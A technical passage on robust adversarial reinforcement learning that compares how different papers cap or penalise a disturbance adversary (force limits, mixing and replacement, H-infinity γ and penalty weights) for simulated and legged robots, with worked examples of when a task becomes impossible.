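The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation lists the robot's actions as joint torques scaled from −1 to 1. At α = 0.1, replacement gives the adversary the full torque range in one step out of ten on average, but the adversary cannot choose which steps. Mixing gives it a torque of up to 0.1 at every step and leaves the agent with up to 0.9. The average action is the same in both cases, but Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden shove and mixing to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot. Under mixing, the adversary can easily push steadily in one direction, which is the worst case for the tank. Under replacement at α = 0.1, the chance that it controls five given steps in a row is one in 100,000.

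In the replacement game, only one player acts at each step, so neither gains by hiding its choice. Tessler and colleagues prove that this game has an optimal deterministic policy and that its upper and lower values are equal. In the mixing game, the agent may need to randomize, and the upper and lower values can differ if it does not.

To choose α, Tessler and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on Hopper, along with several other training settings, using five random seeds per combination. They then tested the agents without an adversary on body masses not used in training. Replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Mixing showed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could change its results drastically. They chose 0.1 for both methods and reused it on the other robots, where the resulting agents usually did better than those trained without an adversary.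 The inverted pendulum was an exception, possibly because the adversary was too strong for that task.

Some of the improvement may come from extra exploration rather than from training against worst cases. With replacement, agents beat the baseline even without the random noise that normally makes a learner try new actions, because the adversary's interference had the same effect. The best α on Hopper may therefore partly reflect how much exploration the agent needed.

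A later comparison casts doubt on how well these settings transfer. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained both methods with the recommended settings and reported the better of the two scores. On undisturbed Hopper it was 2,865, close to the 3,155 of TD3, a standard learning method without an adversary. On HalfCheetah it was only 1,461, against TD3's 9,745.

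### Several adversaries under one cap

A cap limits how hard the adversary can push, but it does not ensure that the agent encounters every push within the cap during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or turns.

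Their remedy is to train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. The chosen adversary adds its action to the agent's. Vinitsky and colleagues limit the agent's action to between −1 and 1 and each adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25. They apply the two limits separately because a limit on the sum would let the agent cancel some of the adversary's pushes by always acting at full strength. An adversary can apply up to a quarter of the agent's maximum torque at every joint, the same ratio as mixing with α = 0.2. They keep this cap fixed and vary the number of adversaries.

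A test for overfitting matched agents with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own and very badly against the others, although every adversary had the same cap. Agents trained against three adversaries did well against all of them.

On eight Hopper tests with altered friction, the average reward was 472 without an adversary, 913 with one, 1,598 with three and 1,565 with five. Performance tended to decline with more than three, perhaps because each adversary got less training. On a separate set of Hopper tests that varied mass and friction, the reward was 1,094 with a single adversary, slightly below the 1,182 without one. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL's single adversary did better because its designers chose where it pushed.

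They also compared the method with domain randomization, which trains the agent in simulators with randomly varied properties, in this case mass and friction. Domain randomization averaged 1,636 on the eight friction tests, nearly the same as training against three adversaries. But its scores were all between 1,560 and 1,710, while the agents trained against three adversaries scored over 2,000 on five tests and only about 600 on the other three. Pushes at the joints evidently prepared those agents for some changes in friction but not others, and a higher cap would not necessarily have closed that gap.

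### How much damage one cap allows

Nie and colleagues also cap the change to each action. The adversary may add any δ with |δ| ≤ ε at each joint, where actions again run from −1 to 1. They do not train a second policy. Instead, they train a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of an action, on the assumption that every later action will suffer the worst allowed change:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + discount factor × E[min Q(s′, a′ + δ)], over |δ| ≤ ε

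Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A search along the critic's gradient finds the worst δ, and the agent learns to do well both with and without it.

Nie and colleagues tuned ε separately for each task. They used 0.15 for the four-legged Ant, 0.3 for a lunar lander, and 0.2 for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and another two-legged walker. In a sweep on Walker2d with attacks of size 0.2, agents trained with ε between 0.20 and 0.25 were the most robust overall. Lower training values worked better against random attacks, while higher values worked better against planned attacks.

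They also varied the cap at test time on Walker2d. The first three columns of rewards are for an ordinary TD3 agent, which scored 3,953 without attacks. The last column is for their robust agent, trained with ε = 0.2, which scored 4,725 without attacks.

| Cap ε in the test | Random size | Full size, random direction | Planned attack | Planned attack on the robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,947 | 3,835 | 2,492 | 4,099 |
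| 0.2 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 740 | 1,172 |
| 0.3 | 3,764 | 2,356 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 3,465 | 1,508 | 95 | 351 |

At a cap of 0.2, full-size changes in random directions reduce the ordinary agent's reward by 9 percent, while planned changes reduce it by 81 percent. A planned attack with a cap of 0.1 does about as much damage as random full-size changes with a cap of 0.3. The cap is therefore an ambiguous measure of an adversary's strength unless the adversary's skill is also known. In H-infinity control, γ does not have this ambiguity because the theory assumes the best possible disturbance player.

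However, training against more skilful attacks does not always make a policy more robust. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, simple linear adversaries improved robustness to changed mass and friction more consistently than attacks that followed the critic's gradient.

### Caps on how often the adversary acts

Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going* (2026), limit both the size and the number of attacks in their training of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. At each step the adversary chooses a change to what the robot senses or does, and a switch b that is 1 if it makes the change and 0 if it doesn't. The size of each change has its own cap, and the switches must satisfy

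Σbₜ ≤ N

so the adversary may attack at no more than N steps of an episode. Unlike in Tessler and colleagues' replacement method, it can save its attacks for the moments when the robot is most vulnerable. In one example it left the robot alone on flat ground and made it fall with a few attacks as it approached a staircase.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Keep on Going* (2025), the adversary can distort the robot's readings of its own body and of the terrain, shift its actions, and scale its joint torques and joint controller gains. These quantities have different units, so no single figure in newtons describes the adversary. Zhang and colleagues set the size caps to match the ranges they used for domain randomization, so they could compare planned and random changes of the same size. Agents trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4 percent of trials with random changes and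 in none with planned ones. Agents trained against the selective adversary succeeded in 97.4 percent of trials with random changes and 95.7 percent with planned ones.

During training, Zhang and colleagues replace the limit N with a penalty λ for each attacked step, just as control theorists replace a limit on energy with a penalty of γ² per unit of energy. The penalty depends on the number of attacks, not their size, so making a larger change during an attack doesn't increase it. Zhang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 10. The attack rate fell as λ rose, but the robot's performance peaked near λ = 0.1. At lower values, the adversary wasted attacks on moments when the robot was stable, and at higher values it attacked too rarely for the agent to learn much.

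Another test multiplied the size caps by 1, 2, 3 and 4. Agents trained against an adversary that attacked at every step lost performance faster than those trained against the selective one. Even in an undisturbed simulation, the agents trained under constant attack had larger losses than agents trained with domain randomization. In 50 trials per terrain on the real robot, agents trained against the selective adversary climbed stairs 84 percent of the time and crossed slopes 90 percent of the time, compared with 47 and 54 percent for agents trained with domain randomization.

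### A limit per step and a charge on the total

A force limit bounds the size of each push but not the total energy of the pushes. If the rain can change the amount of water in the tank by at most f units per step, its energy over n steps can reach nf², which grows without limit as n increases. Mannini and Rawlings prefer this kind of per-step bound.

The penalty on the disturbance in an H-infinity game produces almost the opposite behaviour. At γ = 2, the disturbance player in the tank follows the rule w = 0.190x, so it does nothing when the water is at its target and pushes harder than 1 only when the level is more than 5.3 units away. An adversary with a force limit of 1 can push at full strength whether the water is at its target or far from it.

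In this system, lowering γ makes the controller more cautious, but raising the force limit f does not. As with an energy budget when the tank starts at rest, doubling f multiplies every linear controller's worst long-run cost by four, so K = 1 is the best gain for every f. Lowering γ from infinity to γ* gradually raises the gain from 0.618 to 1.

A force limit matters for a walking robot because damage is not proportional to the squared size of a push. The robot may recover completely from one push and fall after another that is twice as large. Its motors also have a maximum torque, and its reward usually depends on forward speed. The limit's effect comes from these features, which the linear-quadratic model leaves out, so the theory of γ is of little use in choosing the limit.

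### Free effort

In RARL, the adversary's reward has no penalty on force, so a larger push earns more reward whenever it does more harm. In the tank, the adversary should always push at the limit and choose only the direction, because the total cost under any linear controller is a convex function of each push. A penalty on energy could keep its pushes below the limit.

There is no such guarantee for a legged robot, since a moderate push at the right moment could trip it more effectively than a large one. Pinto and colleagues do not report how often their adversary's forces reached the limit, but they do illustrate the directions it learned, which are sensible. If the cart is still and the pendulum leans, the adversary pushes the pendulum further over. If the cart is moving fast under an upright pendulum, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so that the cart must speed up further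 to keep the pendulum balanced. In Hopper, the adversary pushes against the motion while the foot is in the air and lifts the foot to reduce friction when it touches the ground.

If the adversary usually pushes as hard as its force limit allows, that limit is a much better guide to the forces the agent meets in training than γ is to the disturbances in an H-infinity game.

### Newtons, body weight and motor range

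A force limit of 40 newtons is hard to interpret without the robot's weight and the point where the force acts. A value of γ is also hard to interpret alone, because it is a ratio of output to disturbance and depends on the units of both. Measuring the disturbance in pounds instead of newtons changes γ and γ* by the same factor, however, so a level 10 percent above γ* stays 10 percent above it. A force limit has no such computed threshold, so researchers relate it to a property of the robot or its surroundings.

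Recent work on legged robots sets the adversary's limit on several scales. *ADAPT* (2026) uses newtons, training a humanoid with forces of up to 40 newtons on the torso and testing it with up to 60. It also tests a 4-kilogram payload, which it counts as outside the training range even though the payload weighs only about 39 newtons. A limit in newtons therefore also needs a description of the load.

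*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) tests the two-legged robot Bolt with over 300 pushes. The paper measures the largest push Bolt survives as force in percent of body weight times duration in seconds. A push of 4 percent of body weight for one second would change the speed of a free body of any mass by about 0.4 metres per second, so this measure makes robots of different sizes easier to compare. The result still depends on direction, as Bolt withstood pushes from behind and the sides better than those from the front.

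Force limits can also be based on joint strength. According to *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a system called FALCON takes the joints' torque limits into account when it sets the forces on a humanoid's hands during training. The largest suitable force then varies with the robot's posture, because the same force puts more torque on the shoulder when the arm is outstretched than when it is close to the body.

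## Penalty weights and gain constraints in trained agents

A force limit lets the adversary push at full strength at every step. Some researchers instead subtract a penalty for effort from the adversary's reward, as the H-infinity game does with γ². The theory of γ, including a threshold below which no policy succeeds, could in principle apply to these methods, but most of them change the penalty in ways that move or remove the threshold.

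### The actor, the disturber and the critic

Morimoto and Doya took an ordinary reward r(x, u) and added a term for the disturbance:

q = r(x, u) + γ²|w|²

The agent, called the actor, chooses u to make the total of q large, and the disturber chooses w to make it small. The new term is positive because q is a reward, so the disturber still incurs a penalty of γ² per unit of energy in w.

A third learner, the critic, estimates the total of q still to come from each state. The two policies add random noise to their outputs. When the result is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts its output towards the noise it has just tried, and the disturber shifts away from its own. If the learner has a model of how u and w move the state, it can skip this trial and error, because the slope V′ of the critic's estimate gives both best replies directly:

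u = ½R⁻¹BᵀV′ and w = −½γ⁻²CᵀV′

Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre. For the linearized pendulum, they set γ = 2 and started from a controller that already kept the pendulum upright, and learning reproduced the Riccati solution. In a harder task, the motor had to swing the pendulum up from below, with γ = 0.22 and a reward of cos θ − 1 − 0.04u², where θ is the angle from upright.

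The swing-up policy trained with a disturber still worked when the pendulum had three times the mass and a friction coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.01. A policy trained without a disturber failed on the altered pendulum, although it needed fewer swings on the original one.

### How close the pendulum came to the threshold

Morimoto and Doya warn that no suitable policy exists if γ is too small. They do not say where the limit lies, but for this pendulum it is easy to work out. The doctoral thesis by Morimoto, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, lists the matrices of the linear experiment. The disturbance is a torque that acts exactly as the motor's torque does, so B = C, and the two best replies combine into

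w = −(R/γ²)u

The disturber always opposes the motor with a fixed fraction of the motor's torque. In the linear experiment R = 1 and γ = 2, so the fraction is a quarter. The fraction reaches one when γ² = R. For any smaller γ, the disturber can cancel the motor's torque and incur a smaller penalty than the actor does for producing it. The actor then scores no better than a pendulum without a motor, whatever it tries. For the linear pendulum γ* is therefore √R, or 1.

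In the swing-up task, R = 0.04, so √R = 0.2. If the disturbance is again a torque on the same axis, γ = 0.22 is only 10 percent above the threshold, and the disturber cancels 83 percent of the motor's torque. The second adversary is then much stronger relative to the motor than the first, but this can't be seen from the γ values of 2 and 0.22 without R. The adversary's strength may explain why the policy coped with such a heavy pendulum and why it needed extra swings on the light one.

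The thesis compares different values of γ, which Morimoto calls the robustness criterion. The conference paper uses a single value for each task and does not explain the choice.

### A charge for force on a cart and pole

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, used neural networks and changed the form of the charge. Their disturber maximizes the average of

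c − η²‖w‖

where c is the cost of a step and ‖w‖ is the size of the force, not its square. The task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The cost is the squared position of the cart plus 20 times the squared angle of the pole, each measured as a fraction of its limit. They set η to 1 and also capped the disturbance at 5, against a maximum of 20 for the agent's own force. A constant push at the cap therefore pays only if it raises the average cost by more than 5 per step, which is the cost of a pole leaning at half its limit angle.

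The agent has a constraint of its own. Han and colleagues train a network L(s) to predict the total cost of the next ten steps, and they use it as a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that should shrink over time. With their settings, the agent must satisfy, on average,

L(s′) − L(s) ≤ ‖w‖ − 2c

where s′ is the next state. Adding this up over an episode cancels the L terms in between, as the P terms cancelled in the guarantee for the linear game. What remains is a bound on the total cost: at most half the total force, plus a term for the starting state.

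In the tests, a single blow of 80 to 120 struck the cart, at least 16 times the largest disturbance in training. The pole fell less often under the policy than under RARL, a standard learning method without an adversary, or two controllers that had the correct model, one of them LQR. The policy also kept the pole up for most combinations of cart mass and pole length, with lengths from 0.4 to 4 times the training value. Its total cost was slightly higher than that of the other learned policies, partly because its episodes lasted longer.

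The comparison with RARL does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two methods also train the agent differently. The forces applied in testing also lie far outside the range used in training, so the gain bound does not explain why the policy withstood them.

### A dissipation inequality for both policies

In control theory, a dissipation inequality says that a system cannot store more energy than a disturbance supplies. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, imposed one on both the agent and the adversary:

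E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖)

F is a learned function that plays the role of stored energy, r is the reward, and λ is a gain bound fixed before training. To enforce the inequality, they move everything to one side,

D = F(s′) − F(s) + ½(‖r‖ − λ²‖w‖)

and subtract a multiple of D from the objective of each policy. For the agent, this adds a reason to keep the system stable. For the adversary, Zhai and colleagues intend it to discourage pushes that destabilize the system.

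This formula differs from the H-infinity game in two ways. First, D falls as ‖w‖ grows, so subtracting it from the adversary's objective rewards a harder push, whereas the H-infinity game penalizes one. Only the F(s′) term restrains the adversary, by penalizing the push's effect on the system. Second, control theory tries to keep the output small because it is an error, whereas the agent tries to increase its reward. An agent that earns a steady reward with no disturbance eventually violates the bound for every λ. The experiments therefore support the method as a way to stabilize training, but provide little evidence about gain.

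As such, it did well. Zhai and colleagues varied the masses of two body parts between 0.1 and 1.9 times their training values, in 100 combinations, and counted those in which the robot failed in fewer than 2 percent of episodes. All methods used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method:

| Method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
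| PPO without an adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Mixing, from Tessler and colleagues | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Domain randomization over the test masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Dissipation constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

They then raised the adversary's force limit from 1.3 to 5.8 in steps. On the two pendulums, RARL's results dropped sharply above a certain force limit, while the constrained method tolerated stronger adversaries. On HalfCheetah the limit made little difference, and on Hopper the results of both methods fluctuated.

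The constrained method also produced a controller that flew a real quadcopter without further training. Its normalized error was lower than a conventional controller's in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32), but higher in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). The quadcopter flew through two racing gates carrying up to 99 grams.

### Cost per newton on legged robots

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, applied a gain constraint to four-legged robots. The adversary is a network that looks at the robot's state and chooses a force in three dimensions. The cost C is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot actually earns for following commands, staying level and keeping its height. This avoids the trouble with rewards in Zhai and colleagues' version, because C is an error to keep small. The constraint is

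Σ E[C(s) − η‖d(s)‖] < 0

where d(s) is the force in state s. In words, the total cost must stay below η times the total size of the forces, so η is a cost per newton.

Holding a robot to this at every step would be too strict, since one bad step may be part of a good recovery. Long and colleagues therefore train a network V to estimate future cost and require

G = E[η‖d(s)‖ − C(s) + V(s) − V(s′)] > 0

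A step that leads to a better state makes V(s′) smaller than V(s) and so relaxes the constraint.

They enforce it by dual gradient descent, a method that treats the importance of a constraint as one more quantity to learn. Each round of training has four updates:

1. The agent improves its ordinary PPO objective plus ν times G, where ν is a multiplier.
2. The adversary improves C − η‖d‖.
3. The multiplier changes by minus a step size times G, so it rises while the agent violates the constraint and falls while the agent meets it.
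4. The new η is 0.9 times the old η plus 0.1 times the ratio ΣC/Σ‖d‖ measured in the latest round.

The last update makes η a running average of what the robot has recently achieved, with a memory of roughly ten rounds. A control designer, by contrast, chooses γ and can set it too low for any controller to achieve. If the robot gets worse, η rises and the requirement loosens. The robot therefore never faces a level far below what it can reach, but no one chooses the level it ends up with.

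### What the robots withstood

Long and colleagues trained policies for a Unitree Aliengo in 4,096 parallel simulations, with forces clipped at 100 newtons. They compared four versions. The first had the constraint and the learned adversary, and the second had the adversary without the constraint. The third kept the constraint but replaced the adversary with random forces whose maximum grew steadily from 0 to 100 newtons. The fourth, the baseline, used the same random forces without the constraint.

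With a command to walk at 1 metre per second and random forces of up to 100 newtons, the full method matched the baseline on slopes and followed the command better on stairs and uneven blocks. This is a good result because the baseline had trained on exactly these forces. The version with an adversary but no constraint failed immediately on every terrain. Under sudden half-second pushes of 150 newtons, the full method again followed the command most closely.

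In the hardest test, each finished policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it for 500 rounds. The policy trained with the full method survived many attacks on all three terrains, while the other three policies failed at the first attack.

Long and colleagues also trained a Unitree A1 to walk on its hind legs, applying forces of up to 50 newtons during training. In simulation, the robot then received pushes of 100 to 150 newtons for 0.2 seconds at a time and fell much less often than a baseline trained with random forces. The real robots withstood kicks, pulls and collisions with heavy objects, but Long and colleagues show these trials on video and give no success rates.

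The failure without the constraint shows that the adversary alone was not enough, but it does not show that the gain bound was what was missing. The agent cannot directly control η‖d‖, so G mainly adds extra weight on the cost C to its objective, and ν adjusts that weight. A fixed extra weight on C might have prevented some of the failures, but Long and colleagues did not test one.

A preliminary experiment motivated the design. Training for legged robots commonly uses random forces of up to 30 newtons. When Long and colleagues set the maximum at 100 newtons from the start, training collapsed. Raising it gradually prevented the collapse, but the final policy was worse than the one trained against the learned adversary. They conclude that forces can be too severe early in training and too mild later. The collapse directly supports the claim about early training, but the claim about later training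 is less certain because the learned adversary also chose the direction of its forces and was used with the constraint.

### Force size instead of its square

Han et al. and Long et al. both penalize the magnitude of a force, whereas the H-infinity game penalizes the squared magnitude. This difference changes how the adversary behaves.

In the tank game, the cost at the last step is the square of the final water level. If the water would land at y = 2 and the adversary may add up to 1 unit, a full push raises the cost from 4 to 9, a gain of 5, and a half push raises it to 6.25, a gain of 2.25. With a penalty of 4 per unit, the net gain is 1 for the full push and 0.25 for the half push. For y below 1.5, no push is worthwhile. Because the penalty grows in proportion to the push and the gain grows faster than that, the adversary does best either to stay idle or to push as hard as the cap allows.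 If the penalty were on the square of the push, with a weight above the threshold, the adversary would push in proportion to y.

In this model, the penalty weight determines when the adversary pushes, and the force limit determines how hard. The limit is essential because the penalty is proportional to the size of the push. Without a limit, a large enough push would gain the adversary more than the penalty subtracts, however large the weight, so every weight would lie below the threshold.

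When the force is limited to f, the smallest ratio of cost to force that a linear controller can guarantee from rest in the endless tank game is 2f. The rule K = 1 achieves this ratio, and the worst case is steady rain at full strength, which gives a cost of 2f² per step for a force of f. The critical weight therefore doubles when the force limit doubles, whereas γ*² is 2 at any limit. A value of η from a robot trained with a 100-newton limit does not carry over to one trained with a 50-newton limit.

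A legged robot does not fit this model because its cost has an upper bound. Once it has fallen, more force does not raise the cost. In Long and colleagues' version, the adversary's score for a step is C − η‖d‖, so a force larger than the maximum cost divided by η always scores worse than no force. If the maximum cost were 1.5 and η were 0.03 per newton, that limit would be 50 newtons, well below the clip. Because the payoff stays finite at every weight, the sign of a weight that is too low is that the adversary keeps knocking the robot over.

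### Averages over sampled states

The guarantee in H-infinity control covers every disturbance. Long and colleagues prove a theorem of similar form, that the policy meets the constraint if the inequality behind G holds in every state the robot visits in the long run. But training enforces the inequality only on average over sampled states, so the policy can still violate it in a few states, which could be the ones where the robot falls. For example, if 99 percent of the samples meet the inequality with a margin of 1 and the other 1 percent violate it by 50, the average margin is still positive, at 0.49.

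Even the theorem's stricter condition applies only to the adversary whose forces appear in it. A different adversary would lead the robot to other states and change both C and V. The measured ratio of cost to force is therefore a lower bound on the policy's worst ratio, so a weak adversary makes the policy look more robust than it is.

Long and colleagues also model the adversary's choice as a one-step decision. Its score is the cost of the current step minus the charge, so damage that appears later doesn't count. The adversary can learn to push at a bad moment, but this score gives it little incentive to set up a fall over several steps. It would underestimate the worst case in the tank, where steady rain causes damage by accumulating.

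### Making the ratio itself the objective

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, object that constraints of this kind add computation and need delicate tuning. They remove the penalty weight altogether. Their agent minimizes, and their adversary maximizes, the ratio

J = J₁/J₂

where J₁ is the total cost and J₂ is the total squared disturbance, both discounted. This is close to the square of the H-infinity norm, and it returns to squared effort. In simulated robot tasks, Lee and Lee report better robustness to outside forces and to changes in the actuators than standard learning methods achieve.

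A penalty weight is still present in the calculation. Training follows the logarithm of J, whose gradient for the adversary is

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂ = (1/J₁)(∇J₁ − J∇J₂)

The expression in the last brackets is the gradient for an adversary that pays a fixed price for each unit of energy, and the price is the current value of J. Long and colleagues set their weight in nearly the same way, as an average of recent ratios. (Other researchers adjust a penalty until the agent reaches a target performance.)

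If the cost is positive even without a disturbance, an adversary that maximizes the ratio of cost to disturbance energy can improve its score by pushing less. For example, if a push of size a uses energy a² and adds 2a² to a cost of c₀, the ratio is 2 + c₀/a². With c₀ = 0 it is 2 for every a, as in the linear theory from rest. With c₀ = 1 it is 3 at a = 1 and 102 at a = 0.1. Lee and Lee suggest adding a positive constant to the cost where necessary to keep the logarithm defined, and they state that this preserves the structure of the saddle point. In this example, adding the constant makes the smallest available push the best choice, whereas all sizes were equally good without it. The H-infinity bound avoids this problem by keeping the cost of the starting state in a separate term.

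Long and colleagues' weight has a related weakness, since a robot on stairs makes tracking errors even when nothing pushes it. If the adversary is nearly idle, the measured cost per newton is high, which raises η and further discourages pushing. Long and colleagues do not report the values of η, so it is unclear whether this happened.

### Does anyone search for the critical weight?

None of these papers reports a critical weight or describes a search for one:

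| Method | What the adversary's effort means | How the weight is set |
|---|---|---|
| Morimoto and Doya | squared torque | one fixed value per task |
| Han and colleagues | size of the force | fixed at 1 |
| Zhai and colleagues | size of the force, inside the dissipation inequality | fixed before training |
| Long and colleagues | size of the force | running average of measured cost per newton |
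| Lee and Lee | squared disturbance | current ratio of cost to energy |

The adaptive weights suggest how such a search could work for one finished policy. The search would hold the policy fixed and train an adversary against it, starting with a low penalty weight. If the total cost the adversary causes exceeds its total penalty, the ratio of cost to disturbance it achieved is higher than the weight. The search would then use that ratio as the new weight and repeat until no adversary causes more cost than its penalty. The fast methods for computing the H-infinity norm similarly approach it from below. If a robot has some cost even when undisturbed, the search would first have to subtract that cost.

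Long and colleagues came close to this when they trained new adversaries against frozen policies, but they reported how well the robots followed commands, not the ratios. The search would also give only a lower bound, because an attack may fail only because the adversary had not trained long enough. Finding the smallest weight that any policy can meet, the counterpart of γ*, would be harder still, because it would require retraining the agent at each weight.

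### An exact threshold in supervised learning

Supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, offers a closer parallel to the condition on γ. Sinha, Namkoong, Volpi and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let an adversary change the distribution of the training data and charge it for the size of the change. The problem splits into a separate one for each example z₀, which the adversary moves to the point z that maximizes

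ℓ(z) − (λ/2)|z − z₀|²

Here ℓ is the model's loss, λ is the penalty weight, and L is a smoothness constant, meaning that the slope of ℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance. The penalty term curves downward at rate λ and the loss curves upward at a rate of at most L, so the whole expression is strongly concave if λ is greater than L. It then has a single peak, which the adversary can find by gradient ascent.

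In the tank example, the term M(y + w)² curves upward in w at rate 2M and the penalty −γ²w² curves downward at rate 2γ², so the condition λ > L becomes γ² > M, as before.

In the linear-quadratic game, crossing the threshold removes both strong concavity and the finite payoff. With other losses, the payoff can stay finite after strong concavity is lost. For example, the loss 10 cos z has L = 10. With λ = 2 the adversary's best score is still finite, because the loss never exceeds 10, but for an example at z₀ = π the score has one peak on each side. When there are several peaks, a gradient method may stop at a lower one.

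Zhao and You (2020), in *Minimax Q-learning Control for Linear Systems Using the Wasserstein Metric*, connect this penalty to control. Their controller has a set of recorded disturbances, and at each step the opponent may choose a distribution that differs from the recorded one. The opponent's objective is reduced by λ times the squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, where the distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. A designer who trusts the records would choose a large λ.

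They prove that the best controller is the same as in an ordinary game with a penalty of λ|w − w̄|², where w̄ is the average recorded disturbance. They require λI − αCᵀPC to be positive definite, where α is the discount factor. Apart from that factor, this is the H-infinity condition with λ in place of γ². In the tank at λ = 4, with almost no discounting, the opponent shifts every recorded rainfall by 0.78 times y, as in the single-step game, and stretches the spread of the records by a factor of 1.78.

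For a linear system, P gives the threshold exactly. Finding it for a trained agent would require a value for L, which may not exist. A network whose activation functions have kinks generally has no finite smoothness constant. The return of a walking robot is even less smooth, because a slightly harder push can determine whether a foot lands on a step or misses it.

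## When the adversary is too strong for the agent to learn

Pinto and colleagues warn that training can fail if the adversary's force limit is too high. Very large forces bias the agent's experience heavily towards bad outcomes and make learning unstable. In the extreme case, the adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task.

Three different failures fit this warning:

- The task is impossible, because no policy can succeed against an adversary this strong.
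- The inner problem is infinite. A good policy exists, but the adversary can raise its payoff without limit against the policy the agent has now.
- Success is too rare. A good policy exists and the inner problem is finite, but the agent succeeds so seldom that it has almost nothing to learn from.

The three cases have different remedies, but in all of them the reward may drop and stay low, so the learning curve alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

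### When no policy can succeed

One state is enough to show an impossible task. Let

x⁺ = ax + u + w

with a greater than 1, so that any deviation grows by itself, as the lean of a falling pole does. The control is limited to |u| ≤ U and the disturbance to |w| ≤ W, and the controller chooses u before it sees w.

When x is large and positive, the controller does best with u = −U and the adversary with w = W. The next state is then ax − U + W, which is no larger than x if

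x ≤ (U − W)/(a − 1)

The controller can hold every state up to this limit, provided that W ≤ U/a. This condition is necessary because a push of W moves even a state of zero to W, which must not exceed the limit. If W is greater than U/a, the adversary can push the system past the limit from any starting state.

For a = 1.1 and U = 1, this threshold is 0.909. At W = 0.5 the controller can hold states up to 5. From x = 4 the next state is at most 3.9, but from x = 6 the adversary can raise it to 6.1. At W = 0.9 the limit is 1. At W = 0.92 the formula gives a limit of 0.8, but a single push from zero takes the state past it, to 0.92. The range of safe states therefore disappears abruptly as W rises, from 0.909 on either side of zero at the threshold to nothing just above it.

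The state grows slowly at first. At W = 0.92, the worst disturbance moves it from zero to only 1.5 in 20 steps, and the state takes 47 steps to pass 10. Training with 20-step episodes might therefore not reveal that the task is impossible in the long run.

If the controller could see w before choosing u, it could hold some states for any W up to U, a slightly higher threshold. Shorter time steps also raise the threshold, because the growth factor a is then closer to 1.

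The ratio W/U also shows how strict the caps used in adversarial training are. Under Tessler and colleagues' mixing method, U is 1 − α and W is α, so the one-state task is possible as long as α ≤ 1/(1 + a). For a = 1.1, this limit is 0.476, far above the 0.1 they used. Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries have a quarter of the agent's strength, so in this model the agent could withstand them even if deviations quadrupled at every step.

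Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, raised the adversary's limit much further, from 0.1 to 1.0 times the agent's strength over 300 rounds of training. Their adversary adds torques to the joints of the simulated Hopper. At full strength, it drove the agent's reward to zero and kept it there. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the adversary could make the task unsolvable. The zero reward alone would not prove this, since an agent that had merely failed to learn would also score zero. The one-state model supports their conclusion, however, because when W = U, W exceeds U/a for every unstable system.

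### Why this threshold is not γ*

The threshold U/a exists only because the control has a limit. Without that limit, the rule u = −1.1x cancels the known state at each step, and the state never exceeds W, however large W is. More generally, if a linear controller stabilizes a system, it also keeps the state bounded under any capped disturbance, because the effect of each push dies away.

The same system has a γ* even with unlimited control. With a cost of x² + u² per step, γ* is √2.21, or about 1.49. Unlike U/a, it depends on the cost weights and not on U. A weak motor can therefore make the task impossible at a γ well above γ*. As in the tank, the system can also stay stable when γ is below γ*.

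### When the inner problem is infinite

Zhang, Hu and Başar tested RARL's alternating updates on the system used above to demonstrate bisection:

x⁺ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

The cost per step is x² + u², and γ is set to 1.44, so the adversary's penalty is 2.07 per unit of disturbance energy. Since γ* is 0.91, some policies achieve this attenuation level, and the best of them at this level is u = −Kx with K = −5.50. Both players had exact gradients, so sampling errors cannot explain the failure.

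They started the agent at K = −4.6. Without a disturbance, this policy is stable, and each step multiplies the state by 0.63. Its own H-infinity norm is

0.15 × √(1 + 4.6²)/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 1.91

which is greater than 1.44. A steady disturbance of one unit therefore produces a cost of 3.64 per step and a charge of only 2.07. The adversary can make this profit as large as it likes by pushing harder or for longer.

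The same failure appears if the adversary has to use a linear rule, w = −Lx. Each step then multiplies the state by 0.63 + 0.15L, and the adversary's total payoff from x = 1 is

(22.16 − 2.07L²)/(1 − (0.63 + 0.15L)²)

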